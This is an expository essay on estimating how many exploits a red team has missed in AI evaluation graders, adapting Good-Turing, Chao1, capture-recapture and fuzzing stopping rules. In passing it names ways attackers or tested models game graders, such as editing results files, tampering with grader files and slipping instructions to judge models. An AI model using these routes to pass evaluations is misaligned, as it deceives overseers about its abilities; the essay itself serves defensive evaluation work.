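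In one real example, Claude Opus 4.7 had a 61% success rate against a grader that Zhong and colleagues' weakest loop had labelled "robust". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also cautions that finding no risks does not mean that they are low. It notes that results can depend on who is on the red team, their instructions, how many rounds they run and which tools the model can use.

Kaur compared the prompts in two well-known safety benchmarks with 9,089 real requests to chatbots and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real requests. This shows only that the benchmarks differ from ordinary use. They may be closer to what real attackers write, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

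Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues encountered the objection when they tried to measure computer security the way engineers measure reliability. Engineers can in principle list every input a program might receive, but an attacker may invent something nobody has thought of. Attackers also abandon methods that fail and learn from them, so the distribution of attacks keeps changing. Their definition of an attack includes bribing or blackmailing staff, and a developer could similarly buy the test answers from a contractor instead of fooling the grader.

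Learning can make the bound badly misleading even when the attacks are familiar. Littlewood and colleagues give the example of an attacker who guesses passwords and never repeats a guess. If one of 1,000 passwords works, after 999 failures the formula gives an upper bound of 0.3%, but the next guess is certain to succeed. The opposite can happen if attackers try their best ideas first, since later attempts are then less likely to work. The two effects might cancel out, but Littlewood and colleagues leave that question to experiment. They also question whether many small attacks are equivalent to one large attack with the same total effort.

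### Linking one attacker's failures to another's

Littlewood and colleagues thought probability was still useful when attackers are inventive, because nature also produces conditions that engineers failed to foresee. To a system's owner, both cases look like inputs that nobody had considered. This is a fair defence of using probabilities, but unlike a storm, an attacker who has read the test report can pick the one condition that the tests left out.

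Bishop and Povyakalo show how to adjust an upper bound on the failure rate when the mix of cases changes. They divide the tests into classes and multiply the original bound by the largest ratio between a class's share of real use and its share of testing. In their example, 3,000 failure-free tests in five classes give a bound of 0.1%. One class had only six tests, or 0.2% of the total. If that class makes up 10.2% of real use, the ratio is 51 and the bound rises to 5.1%, or 4.0% by an exact calculation. Adding 300 tests to every class would keep the bound at 0.1% even if any one class's share rose by 10 percentage points.

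For an evaluation, the classes could be families of attack, such as tampering with the grader's files or slipping instructions to a judge model. The adjustment helps when the search has neglected a known family, but not when a family is unknown. If a tenth of the next attacker's attempts belong to a family that the search never tried, all of those attempts might succeed, so the bound cannot be lower than 10%. The method also assumes that, within each family, the next attacker's attempts resemble those in the search, which would be false for a more skilled attacker.

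Teams can also measure how well their search predicts other attackers' results. Littlewood and colleagues imagine comparing an owner's conclusions from a test with those of an all-seeing observer, then correcting the owner's later estimates. In practice, a strong attacker held out of the team's usual search could take the observer's place. If such attackers gamed 4 of 20 evaluations that had passed that search, the team should expect roughly one in five of its future passes to fail in the same way. This estimate doesn't require a list of attack families, but it assumes that the next evaluation and attacker resemble the earlier ones. If a much more capable model were released, the old record would be a poor guide.

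A team can replace some of the statistical evidence with an argument from design. Zeng and colleagues, for example, closed off one route of attack by isolating the grader. For the remaining routes, the team can limit its claim to the kind of attacker it tested. After 29 failed campaigns, it can claim with 95% confidence that an attacker built on the same model, with the same access and $500 per campaign, would succeed in less than 10% of campaigns. To claim that the evaluation resists attackers in general, it also needs evidence that other attackers are no better at finding exploits.

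## Estimating the exploits that were not found

A team can learn more about undiscovered flaws from a search that succeeds many times than from one that always fails, because the team can see how often it finds the same flaws again. If 200 successful exploits all rely on the same three flaws, there is probably no fourth flaw that is as easy to find. If they rely on 150 different flaws, many more probably remain. Ecologists face the same problem when they estimate how many species a survey has missed, and testers have borrowed several of their methods.

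### The chance that the next exploit is new

Suppose attackers log 200 successful exploits against a grader. The team sorts them by the flaw each one uses and counts 30 distinct flaws. Twelve of the flaws appear once in the log and six appear twice. The other twelve account for the remaining 176 exploits.

The discovery probability is the chance that the next success from the same search will use a flaw that is not yet in the log. The usual estimate is

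f₁ / n = 12 / 200 = 6%

where f₁ is the number of flaws seen exactly once and n is the number of successes. Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good developed this estimate while breaking codes in the Second World War. Chiu and Chao (2016), in *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors*, repeat Good's intuitive argument for it. Imagine that the log gains one more success, making 201. If that success uses a new flaw, the flaw will appear exactly once in the longer log. But if the successes are independent, their order doesn't matter, and any of the 201 entries could equally well have come last. The chance that the last entry is the only one of its kind is therefore the share of such entries in the log, which is about 12 in 200.

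The same argument gives the chance that the next success will use a flaw seen exactly once so far. That flaw would then appear twice, so the estimate is 2f₂/n, where f₂ is the number of flaws seen twice. This is also 6%, so about 12% of future successes should use flaws that the team has seen once or never. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends Good and Turing's idea to conditions that a machine-learning system has encountered too rarely to handle reliably. A repair based on a single example may be unreliable for the same reason.

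The 6% is a percentage of successes, not attempts. If the attackers needed 2,000 attempts to produce the 200 successes, the chance that their next attempt reveals a new flaw is about 0.6%.

With only 200 successes, the estimate is also imprecise. Its typical error is about 2.4 percentage points, according to a formula that Skorski derives in *Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator* (2021), so the true figure could easily be 2% or 10%. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a much weaker guarantee that holds for any mix of common and rare flaws. At 95% confidence, 200 successes guarantee only that the true figure is within 36 points of the estimate. Narrowing that to five points would take more than 10,000 successes.

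*An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) recommends the same fraction to software companies deciding whether to release a product. The paper calls it a conservative upper bound because it treats every defect seen once as a sign of unseen ones, although some are common defects that happened to appear only once. This makes the estimate slightly too high on average, but it can still be too low in any one test. In the paper's simulation of a program with 20 equally common bugs, the estimate after 25 reports was at least as high as the true value only 53% of the time. A team that needs a real upper bound has to add a margin for sampling error.

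### A minimum for the number of flaws missed

The discovery probability does not tell the team how many flaws remain, because 6% could come from one moderately rare flaw or from a thousand very rare ones. A formula known as Chao1, after the statistician Anne Chao, gives a minimum:

unseen flaws ≥ f₁² / (2f₂) = 12² / (2 × 6) = 12

The grader would then have at least 42 flaws. The flaws the team has found account for about 94% of successes, but they are at most about 71% of all the flaws.

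Schmitz and Rahmann (2025) give a short derivation in *A comprehensive review and evaluation of species richness estimation*. Suppose every flaw is equally easy to find and turns up λ times on average during the search. If the number of times follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events, then the number of flaws seen once should be λ times the number never seen, and the number seen twice should be λ/2 times the number seen once. Writing f₀ for the number never seen, this means

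f₁ / f₀ ≈ λ and f₂ / f₁ ≈ λ / 2

Eliminating λ gives f₀ ≈ f₁² / (2f₂). The log contains twelve flaws seen once and six seen twice, so λ is about 1, and we would expect the red team to have missed about twelve flaws, as many as it saw once.

The formula gives only a minimum because some flaws are harder to find than others. Hard-to-find flaws add far more to the number never seen than to the numbers seen once or twice. Imagine a grader with 10 flaws that each turn up an average of twice per search and 100 flaws that each turn up an average of once every 20 searches. On average, a search would find about 7.5 flaws once and 2.8 twice. From those numbers, the formula would give an estimate of about 10 missed flaws, but the search would actually have missed about 96. Schmitz and Rahmann likewise found in simulations that simple estimates of this kind tend to be too low when a population mixes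 common and rare species and the sample is small.

AI agents seem to fail in a similarly uneven way. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026), Li, Hays and colleagues sorted failures from about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents into 538 kinds, then simulated a tester who draws sessions at random. The chance that the next session would contain a new kind of failure started at around 15% and was still just under 10% after thousands of sessions.

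Both estimates also depend on how the team sorts its successes into distinct flaws. If four of the twelve flaws seen once were actually repeats of common flaws, f₁ would be 8, the discovery probability would fall to 4% and the minimum number of unseen flaws would fall from 12 to about 5. A false alarm by the scorer raises both estimates, because it usually looks like a flaw seen only once. Chiu and Chao describe the same problem in genetics, where errors in reading DNA create species that don't exist. Species seen only once can then make up more than 60% of those in a sample. Chiu and Chao ignore the recorded number of species seen once and estimate it from the numbers seen two, three and four times. A large gap between the estimate and the recorded number suggests that many of the single sightings are mistakes.

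The team should therefore settle on a definition of a distinct flaw before it starts counting. Li and colleagues suggest a practical one, which treats a failure as new if no existing fix would have prevented it. If the definition is too fine, the count is useless. In one of their simulations, every failure counts as new, so the chance of a new failure stays at 5% however long the testing lasts.

### Software testing as species discovery

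Marcel Böhme brought these methods to fuzzing, the automated search for bugs with generated inputs. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treats each input as an animal caught in a survey. The input's species is the path it takes through the program's code, together with whether it causes a crash. Böhme ran AFL, a widely used fuzzer, for a week on libjpeg-turbo, a software library that reads image files.

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
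|---|---|---|
| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths found | 4,944 | about 5,090 |
| Paths seen once | 447 | 95 |
| Paths seen twice | 70 | 42 |
| Estimated chance that the next input finds a new path | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
| Time since the last new path | 18 minutes | 31 seconds |

AFL's standard screen shows the number of paths and crashes found and the time since the last new path, but it doesn't estimate the chance of finding another. The time since the last new path would have been misleading here, because it made the search look further from finished after 24 hours than after 12, although the chance of finding something new had fallen almost tenfold. Waiting times between discoveries vary so much by chance that estimates based on only the latest wait sometimes changed by a factor of 10,000 within seconds. The Good–Turing estimate was much steadier because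 it uses data from the whole search.

The estimate also gave a reasonable prediction. After a day and 125 million inputs, 95 paths had been seen exactly once, which implied one new path for every 1.3 million inputs. Over the next six days, AFL found about one for every 2.8 million, which is plausible because the rate falls as the search continues.

Chao1 did worse. After 24 hours, its estimate was that at least 107 paths remained, which would mean that AFL had found at most 97.9% of those it could reach. Böhme's commentary on the example recommends stopping around this point. But AFL found about 300 more paths by the end of the week, so the true share after a day was no higher than about 94.5%. The estimate at twelve hours had been too high, with a total of around 6,400 paths. By the end of the week, AFL had found 5,392 and the estimate had fallen to 5,408. A "minimum" calculated from one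 log can therefore be too high or too low, especially when the search adjusts to what it finds.

The fuzzer never crashed the program, so the risk of a crash could not be estimated from the number of crashes alone. Counting paths helps because the first input to crash the program would belong to a new species. The chance of finding a new species is therefore an upper limit on the chance of finding a crash, subject to the error in the estimate. A red team with no successes could try something similar by sorting its failed attempts according to how the grader handled them, such as which checks each one passed. This works only if a successful exploit would count as a new kind of behaviour.

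Estimates of undiscovered exploits cover only failures that the test can recognise. Böhme's *Assurance in Software Testing* (2018) gives the example of an input that secretly gains extra permissions on a computer. A fuzzer that watches for crashes and memory errors could trigger this and record nothing unusual. Similarly, exploits that a scorer misses don't appear in a red team's log.

### Comparing what two teams found

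When two teams search separately, their overlap provides another estimate of the total. Suppose one team finds 20 flaws, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's flaws. If it also found half of all the flaws, its 15 must be half of the total:

20 × 15 / 10 = 30

The teams have found 25 different flaws between them, so about five remain. This method is called capture–recapture because ecologists use it to count animals. They catch some, mark and release them, and then check how many animals in a later catch are marked. Software engineers have used the same method to estimate how many faults remain in a program after separate inspectors have checked it.

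The calculation assumes that the second team is equally likely to find a flaw whether or not the first team found it. This is false if some flaws are easy for everyone to find. The grader might have 10 obvious flaws, which both teams find, and 100 obscure ones, of which one team finds 10 and the other finds five. If the teams came across the obscure flaws at random, there is a 58% chance that they would have none in common. In that case, their lists would contain 20 and 15 flaws with 10 in common, as before, and the formula would still give 30, although the true total would be 110.

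Shared habits cause the same error. Two attackers built on the same language model may try the same ideas and miss the same flaws, and so may two human teams that have read the same guide to cheating benchmarks. Their lists of exploits will then overlap heavily, which makes the search look nearly complete. Teams that exchange notes while they work have the same problem.

Specialists can cause the opposite error. If one team tampers with files while the other tries to mislead a judge model, their lists may barely overlap even if each has found nearly everything in its own area. The formula would then give a total that is much too high, or no answer at all if the lists don't overlap. The estimate is also unstable when the numbers are small. With seven flaws in common instead of ten, the estimated total would be 43.

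A team can avoid some of these problems by measuring what share of the flaws found by a held-out attacker its usual search had already found. If the attacker finds 15 flaws and the usual search had already found 10 of them, the search covers about two thirds of what an attacker of that kind would find. The team can calculate this share without estimating the total number of flaws, but it still reflects only that attacker's strengths.

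### How far ahead a log can predict

A team deciding whether to continue may care less about how many flaws exist than about how many it would find with more work. *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (Eriksson, 2026) warns against confusing these questions. A thousand undiscovered flaws could be so obscure that another month of searching would reveal none.

The classic example comes from the naturalist Alexander Corbet, who spent two years in the early 1940s trapping butterflies in Malaya. He caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times and so on, and asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species another two years would bring. Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2015), in *Estimating the number of unseen species*, show the answer given by a formula that Good and George Toulmin published in 1956:

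118 − 74 + 44 − 24 + … − 12 + 6 = 75

For a new search t times as long as the first, the formula multiplies the number of species seen once by t, the number seen twice by t², the number seen three times by t³ and so on, then alternately adds and subtracts the results. This works well as long as the new search is no longer than the first. When t is greater than 1, the later terms grow very quickly, and random variation in them overwhelms the result. If Corbet had planned to return for four years instead of two, the formula would predict 8,388 new species from the same 15 columns of his table, but −188,220 without the last column.

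Orlitsky and colleagues reduced the weight of the unstable terms and proved that the resulting estimates can predict what a search up to about log n times as long as the original will find, where n is the original number of observations. They also proved that no method can predict much further for every possible mix of common and rare species. The logarithm is about 5 for 200 observations and only about 14 for a million, and the exact limit depends on how much error the user will accept. The guarantee also measures error against the largest possible number of discoveries, one for every new observation, so it offers little help to a team that expects fewer than 10 new flaws from its next 200 successes.

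Predictions that go further need an assumption about the flaws nobody has seen. One is that their number is limited, which allows Böhme to estimate the new flaws in the next m successes as

f₀ × [1 − (1 − f₁ / (n f₀ + f₁))^m]

with the Chao1 figure as f₀. Another is that the flaws follow a power law, with ever more of them at ever lower frequencies. Eriksson shows that in this case a search r times as long as the first should find about S × [(1 + r)^α − 1] new ones, where S is the number of flaws found so far and α is the share of them seen only once. Applied to the log of 200 successes, the two formulas give these results.

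| Further successes | New flaws if the total is limited | New flaws under a power law |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 8 | 10 |
| 2,000 | 12 | 48 |

The formulas give nearly the same prediction for a search of the same length, but their predictions for one ten times as long differ by a factor of four, and no one can tell from the log which is right. Biologists often make predictions only for samples up to twice the original size, and the same limit would suit a red team. Schmitz and Rahmann found that some newer methods were accurate for samples up to 10 times larger, but those methods require the size of the whole population, which has no clear equivalent in a search for exploits.

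Even a short-range prediction can fail if the search changes. Böhme used the first 10 minutes of a fuzzing run to predict how much of a program's code the fuzzer AFL would have tested after 15 minutes. The prediction was a rise from 70.5% to 71.7%, but coverage reached 83.3% because AFL had found a way into a new part of the program. Eight of the 11 predictions in that experiment were within about one percentage point, but most of those eight were made later in the run, when little was left to find.

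### Forecasting failures from small probabilities

These methods need a log that includes successful attacks. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that can work before any attack has succeeded. It relies on the fact that a language model can respond differently each time it receives the same prompt. A model may refuse a harmful request almost every time and still answer it once in 10,000 tries. The researchers call the chance that a prompt gets a harmful answer its elicitation probability.

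A company might test 1,000 prompts before release and receive millions afterwards. The most dangerous of those millions will probably be worse than anything in the test. The researchers use three steps to estimate how much worse.

1. They measure the elicitation probability p of every test prompt. They usually calculate it from the probabilities that the model assigns to each word of a particular harmful answer. They can also ask for many responses and count the harmful ones.
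2. They convert each probability into a score, −log(−log p), and take the ten highest. For many kinds of data, statistical theory predicts that the highest scores will lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of how rare they are.
3. They fit that line and extend it to the number of prompts expected after release.

Suppose, for example, that the top 1% of prompts each have at least a 1 in 100,000 (10⁻⁵) chance of producing a harmful answer, and the top 0.1% each have at least a 1 in 1,000 (10⁻³) chance. Here, looking at prompts ten times rarer multiplies the exponent by 0.6. If this pattern continues, the exponent will be −1.8 for the top 0.01% and −1.08 for the top 0.001%. A tester who tried 1,000 prompts once each would probably see no harmful answers, but the best of 100,000 prompts would produce one about 8% of the time.

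Many weak prompts can also add up to a serious risk. If 100,000 prompts each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of working, there is a 63% chance that at least one will work.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. An AI model wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance, and the researchers used 100 to 1,000 of them to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the researchers used 900 prompts to predict the highest probability among 90,000.

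The method's forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Low forecasts are more dangerous than high ones because they can lead a developer to think a model is safe. The average forecast was off by a factor of about 50, but only about a quarter were off by more than a factor of ten, so some of those errors must have been extreme. Most of the extreme errors probably involved tiny probabilities, because the average error was less than two percentage points.

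In a smaller test, the researchers counted any response that contained a key word from the instructions, which is closer to what an attacker wants. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether any prompt would work more than half the time. The researchers also used their method to choose between spending a fixed budget on many prompts from a cheap attacking model or fewer from an expensive one. It chose correctly 63% of the time, only slightly better than the 54% from always picking the option that was more often right. When the two options differed by a factor of more than 100, it was right 79% of the time.

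The forecast can fail for several reasons. It depends on only the ten highest-scoring prompts, so a different test set may give a different answer. If the test set is too small, even those ten scores may fall below the range where the straight line applies. The method also assumes that later prompts will come from the same source as the test prompts, and Jones and colleagues did not test attackers who adjust to the model's replies. Their largest forecasts covered about 1,000 times as many prompts as the test, while a popular model receives billions of prompts.

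A red team that attacks a grader can use the method only where there is a small probability to measure, such as a judge model's 1-in-1,000 chance of accepting a bad answer. A script that always gives the same verdict on the same answer has no such probability, but the team could instead measure how often the tested model writes an answer that fools the script.

### Why a team needs a frozen copy

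Good–Turing and Chao1 depend on attackers finding the same flaw more than once. If the team repairs each flaw as soon as someone finds it, every flaw in the log appears exactly once, and the estimated discovery probability is 100% even if the team has just repaired the last one. The automated loops in Zhong et al. and Zeng et al. repair the grader after a successful attack, so a simple count of successful attacks can't support these estimates.

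The solution is to keep a frozen copy of the evaluation that nobody repairs during the count. Attackers continue to work on this copy while the team repairs another. Each campaign should start without knowing what the others have found, and the team should log every success, including repeats. This costs money because the team pays for exploits it already knows about, but it needs the repeats to estimate how complete the search is. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas explain that public lists of software bugs are unsuitable for this kind of estimate because most bugs appear on them once, however many people ran into them, and the lists often mix reports about different versions. Bug bounties that discard duplicate reports also lose the record of repeats.

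An estimate from the frozen copy doesn't automatically apply to the repaired version, because an easy exploit can hide harder ones. An attacker who can pass by editing a results file has no reason to look for a subtle weakness in the scoring. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas compare such a bug to a closed door with other bugs behind it. They argue that their estimate already covers the hidden bugs, since no more users can reach them than reach the door. This is true of the software as tested, but repairing the first bug exposes the others. If one known flaw accounts for 80 of the 200 successes, repairing it will force attackers to try something else in 40% of the cases that used to succeed, and the 6% estimate doesn't cover what they will find. After a round of repairs, the team therefore needs to freeze the new version and start a new count.

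The count also assumes that successes are independent. An attacker who has found one trick will often use it again, or find several related flaws in quick succession. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), which applies Good–Turing and Chao1 to answers sampled from language models, notes that shuffling grouped samples makes the discovery curve smoother but doesn't make the samples independent. Eriksson treats each day's catch of butterflies as one observation, and a red team can do the same with campaigns. Suppose the 200 successes came from 20 campaigns, and 18 of the flaws turned up in only one campaign each. The next campaign should then reveal about 18/20, or 0.9, new flaws. Treating the successes as independent would give only about 0.6, because a campaign produces 10 successes on average and each has a 6% chance of being new.

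Sampling also stops being random when an attacker learns from earlier campaigns, as some fuzzers learn from earlier inputs. Li and colleagues' method can correct for a tester who picks some tasks more often than real users would, but only if the tester knows how much more often. Nobody knows this for an attacker that invents its own methods.

If there are no successes, the team has no counts to use in Good–Turing or Chao1 and has to rely on the upper bounds for a series of failures. If the log has many successes but no flaw seen only once, the estimated discovery probability is zero. This means only that any remaining flaws are probably rare in this kind of search, and they may still be serious. Li and colleagues point out that no amount of sampling can put an upper bound on the expected harm from unseen failures if an extremely rare one could do unlimited damage.

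A flaw can also be absent from the log because nobody looked for it. Böhme notes that estimates from a fuzzing run apply only to inputs the fuzzer can generate. If nobody on a red team tries to slip instructions to a judge model, no flaw of that kind can appear in the log. The formulas would then give the same estimate whether the judge model had ten such flaws or none.

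## Measuring how much of the evaluation was searched

A team can't tell from its log of exploits whether it overlooked part of the evaluation, so it also needs a record of where it searched. Software testers keep such a record by measuring code coverage, the share of a program's code that their tests have run. They often stop testing when coverage levels off. Researchers have checked this rule on thousands of test runs, with mixed results.

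### Fuzzing and code coverage

A fuzzer usually starts from a few valid inputs, called seeds. For a program that reads images, these might be ordinary image files. The fuzzer changes one at random, runs the program on the result and checks for a crash or another sign of a bug. It can do this thousands of times a second.

Many fuzzers also use coverage to guide the search. *SoK* (Schloegel, Bars and colleagues, 2024), a review of 150 fuzzing papers, credits AFL with popularising this approach. When an input reaches new code, the fuzzer keeps it as another seed. Suppose a bug appears only if a file begins with the four characters RIFF. Random guessing would produce them about once in 4.3 billion tries. But if the program checks the characters one at a time, each correct character leads to new code, so the fuzzer can keep that input and work on the next character. Each character takes about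 256 tries, or roughly 1,000 for all four.

A fuzzer can't find a bug in code that it never runs, so low coverage is a good reason to continue. But testers can't wait for 100% coverage, because many programs contain code that no input can reach. *Reachable Coverage* (Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) explains that no method can always identify this code. Testers therefore watch how fast coverage is growing. *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing* (Liyanage, Lee and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of stopping when a fuzzer covers fewer than 10 new branches (routes a program can take at a decision) in 15 minutes.

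### The cost of finding one more bug

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, studied how the number of bugs found grows with effort, using more than four years of processor time on almost 300 open-source programs. Twice as many machines would find the same known bugs in half the time. But each doubling added only a roughly constant number of new bugs, so every further bug could require twice as many machines as the one before.

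Böhme and Falk simulated the extra machines by recording when one fuzzer made each discovery and dividing those times by the number of machines, so a bug that took one machine six hours would take two machines three. The faster rediscovery of known bugs follows from assuming that time divides this way. But the growing number of machines needed to find each new bug comes from the data, and the same pattern applies to time. If a fuzzer finds one new bug in its second week, it will probably need weeks three and four to find the next, and weeks five to eight to find the one after that.

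This pattern arises when some bugs are much harder to trigger than others. For example, a program might have one bug that 1 in 1,000 inputs triggers, another that 1 in 2,000 triggers, another that 1 in 4,000 triggers, and so on. Each time the number of inputs tested doubles, testers are likely to find about one more bug.

Böhme and Falk apply their rule to a company that finds nothing in a month on 25,000 machines, then finds and fixes five critical bugs after a month on 2.5 million. They estimate that an attacker with 5 million machines would have about a 15% chance or less of finding another. This looks too low. A hundredfold increase in machines is 6.6 doublings, so the company found an average of 0.75 bugs per doubling. The attacker has twice as many machines as the company, and at that rate one more doubling would give at least an even chance of finding another bug.

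Some searches did not follow the rule. On Wireshark, a program that inspects network traffic, the equivalent of 64 machines covered no more code than eight did. On libxml2, which reads XML files, coverage suddenly began to grow faster. Böhme and Falk extended that run to three months and found two phases of steady growth, the second of which would have been missed by anyone who stopped during the first.

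A fuzzer can also stop finding bugs because it can't reach the ones that remain. In *The Saturation Effect in Fuzzing*, Groce and Regehr report that they have often seen one fuzzer stop finding bugs and a different one then find many in the same program. For example, Csmith, which writes programs for testing compilers, cannot write code that compares pieces of text, so it won't find bugs in how a compiler handles such comparisons, however long it runs.

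Groce and Regehr reached a similar limit while fuzzing a compiler for Solidity, a language for blockchain programs. More than a month of work and a billion compilations had produced only a few more bugs. They then gave the fuzzer a broader set of starting files, and it found new bugs, including some in a component it had never tested. A red team whose discoveries have become rare may likewise gain more from a new kind of attacker than from doubling the old one's budget.

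### Tests of the stopping rule

*Green Fuzzing* (Lipp, Elsner and colleagues, 2023) measured how many bugs testers would miss by stopping early. Its data show that both crashes and coverage can mislead testers about when to stop. In tests of a small program called size, one fuzzer caused no crashes for almost 18 hours, while its coverage kept rising until the fuzzer reached the faulty code. Another fuzzer found every detectable bug in about 7.5 hours, but its coverage rose for another 11.5 hours in code that seemed irrelevant to security.

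Lipp and colleagues therefore track coverage only of risky-looking functions (small units of code). A machine-learning model picks these out before the search, using signs such as code complexity and warnings from code-checking tools. The search ends when the fuzzer has reached almost no new risky functions for a set period of two to eight hours.

The study used 240 bugs, of which 121 helped train the model and 119 tested the stopping rule. The researchers ran eight fuzzers on each of eight programs 20 times, for a total of 1,280 campaigns of 24 hours each. Their main result covers only four of the eight programs, where the rule stopped 6 to 12 hours earlier than waiting for crashes to level off and missed fewer than 0.5 of 12.5 bugs on average. On the other four, the rule often stopped later, and the extra time sometimes revealed another bug. Across all the settings, it saved an average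 of 4.1 hours and missed bugs in 11.5% of the campaigns that had any to find.

The rule saved less time when compared with waiting for ordinary coverage to level off. In 94.3% of campaigns, it missed no bugs and saved an average of 1.7 hours. In the other 5.7%, it saved 9.6 hours but missed at least one bug. About a quarter of the total saving therefore came from campaigns that stopped too soon.

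Testers of unfamiliar software would probably do worse. For each program, Lipp and colleagues chose a version of the model that flagged at least 90% of the buggy functions, which they could do only because they knew where the bugs were. They argue that developers could tune the model on older versions of the same program. One program also contained 77 of the 119 bugs, while the others had four to nine each, so missing half a bug would matter more in most programs than the average suggests.

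The programs in that study did not change during testing. In *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing*, Shirai, Nourry and colleagues (2025) examined testing that continues while developers work on the code. They collected about 1.12 million sessions from 878 projects that use OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source software. A typical project has one session a day, lasting about 10 minutes.

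The first fuzzing session found a bug in 36% of projects and the second in 20%. The share fell below 5% by the 26th session, then stayed around 2.2% through more than 2,000 sessions. At that rate, daily sessions would still find bugs in a project on about eight days a year. Many of these bugs are probably new to the code, since Shirai and colleagues cite an earlier study in which recent changes introduced 77% of the bugs that fuzzing found. Red-teamers may likewise keep finding exploits in an evaluation that its developers keep repairing or extending.

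Coverage stayed the same in 61% of the sessions that found no bug and in 20.5% of those that did. Flat coverage therefore reduces the odds that a session found a bug to about a third of what they were. That is useful evidence, but anyone who ignored every session with flat coverage would miss a fifth of the sessions that found bugs. Coverage fell in another 28% of the sessions that found bugs, probably because developers had added or changed code that the fuzzer did not yet reach.

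### Whether coverage predicts bugs

Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman (2022), in *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking*, ran 10 fuzzers on 24 programs for 23 hours. Code coverage correlated very strongly with the number of bugs found. But ranking the fuzzers by coverage agreed only moderately with ranking them by bugs found, so the fuzzer with the best coverage could be the worst at finding bugs. One-hour tests also predicted the 23-hour results poorly.

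Part of the disagreement may come from noise in the bug counts. Madadi, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *In Bugs We Trust*, repeatedly split the same set of programs in half and ranked the fuzzers on each half. The two rankings by bugs agreed only weakly, because bugs are rare and which fuzzer finds them depends partly on chance. Ranking the fuzzers by coverage on one half predicted the bug ranking on the other half better than ranking them by bugs did. On another set of programs, designed for counting bugs, coverage and bug rankings predicted it about equally well.

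These studies compare fuzzers after a fixed time, so they support using coverage to choose between attackers more than using it to decide when to stop. Groce and Regehr describe two ways coverage can fail as a stopping signal. It can level off while a fuzzer is still finding bugs, if the measure is too coarse to capture what the fuzzer is exploring. It can also keep rising after the fuzzer has stopped finding anything useful. For example, AFL may keep finding new ways to make a compiler reject an input.

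Tests that run all of a program's code can still miss a bug. In *Risk Estimation in Differential Fuzzing via Extreme Value Theory*, Baez, Frias and colleagues (2025) describe a one-line program that combines a secret number with a user's guess and then waits for a time that depends on the result. An attacker can learn about the secret by timing the program. A single input runs all of the code, but testers can detect the leak only by comparing the waiting times for different inputs.

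### Fuzzers that learn as they search

Testers also use coverage data to estimate what a search has missed. However, *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) notes that fuzzers that learn from their results violate the assumption of independent sampling behind Good–Turing. In the earlier example, the chance that the next input triggers the bug starts at 1 in 4.3 billion but rises to about 1 in 256 once the fuzzer has found three of the four characters. The resulting error, called adaptive bias, tends to make testers underestimate the remaining risk. Böhme expects it to shrink as discoveries slow down.

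*Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) proposes two kinds of correction. The Reset method counts only code seen exactly once since the fuzzer last added a seed, because each new seed changes the search. The Mean Local method makes a separate estimate for each seed, then averages the estimates, weighted by how often the fuzzer uses each seed.

*Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) tested the Reset and Mean Local methods. On average, Reset underestimated the chance of reaching new code by a factor of about 2,600, so a tester who relied on it could stop far too early. Mean Local overestimated that chance by a factor of about 70.

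Lee and Böhme also corrected an error that affects fuzzers whether or not they learn. Good–Turing counts every new piece of code as a separate discovery, even if one input reached a thousand pieces at once. In their example, the 100th input enters a rarely used part of a program, and the estimated probability jumps from 0.04 to 10.21, though a probability cannot exceed 1. Their method counts the inputs that reached code seen only once, and its estimate rises from 0.02 to 0.03.

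In a test on the database program SQLite, with a fuzzer that did not learn, the chance of reaching new code fell below 1 in 1,000 after about 6 minutes. The Good–Turing estimate took almost six hours to reflect this, while the new method took seven minutes. For fuzzers that learn, combining the new method with Mean Local reduced the average error from a factor of 70 to about 33. A red team can apply the same idea by counting an exploit that combines five new tricks as one discovery when it estimates the chance of another discovery.

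These estimates concern new code, most of which contains no bug. On four programs with bugs, even Lee and Böhme's method overstated the chance that the next input would reveal a new bug by a factor of roughly 40 to 350.

Another approach is to estimate how much code a fuzzer could ever reach, using Chao1 and similar formulas, and stop when the fuzzer has covered nearly all of that code. *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) reports that these estimates tend to be too low. But *Better Distributional Fit Does Not Improve Reachable Coverage Estimation in Fuzzing*, by many of the same researchers later that year, describes them as often too high. The later study tried six statistical models on seven programs, and the model that fitted the data best gave no better estimates than the existing formulas.

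*Evaluating Impact* sets out a preregistered plan to test a possible stopping signal. The signal appears when the number of items seen exactly once equals the number seen exactly twice. The hypothesis is that, by then, adaptive bias is negligible and the number of unseen items is at most the number seen once. In the libjpeg-turbo search described earlier, the signal had not appeared after a day, and the fuzzer went on to find about 300 more paths.

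The limit on unseen items can be proved mathematically when all items are equally easy to find, but it can fail badly when they are not. For example, an evaluation might have 20 common flaws that each turn up 2.5 times per search on average, and 1,000 rare ones that each turn up once in 1,000 searches. A typical search would find about five flaws once and five twice, and miss about 1,000. Attanayake and colleagues accept that such cases can exist and ask whether they are rare in real software.

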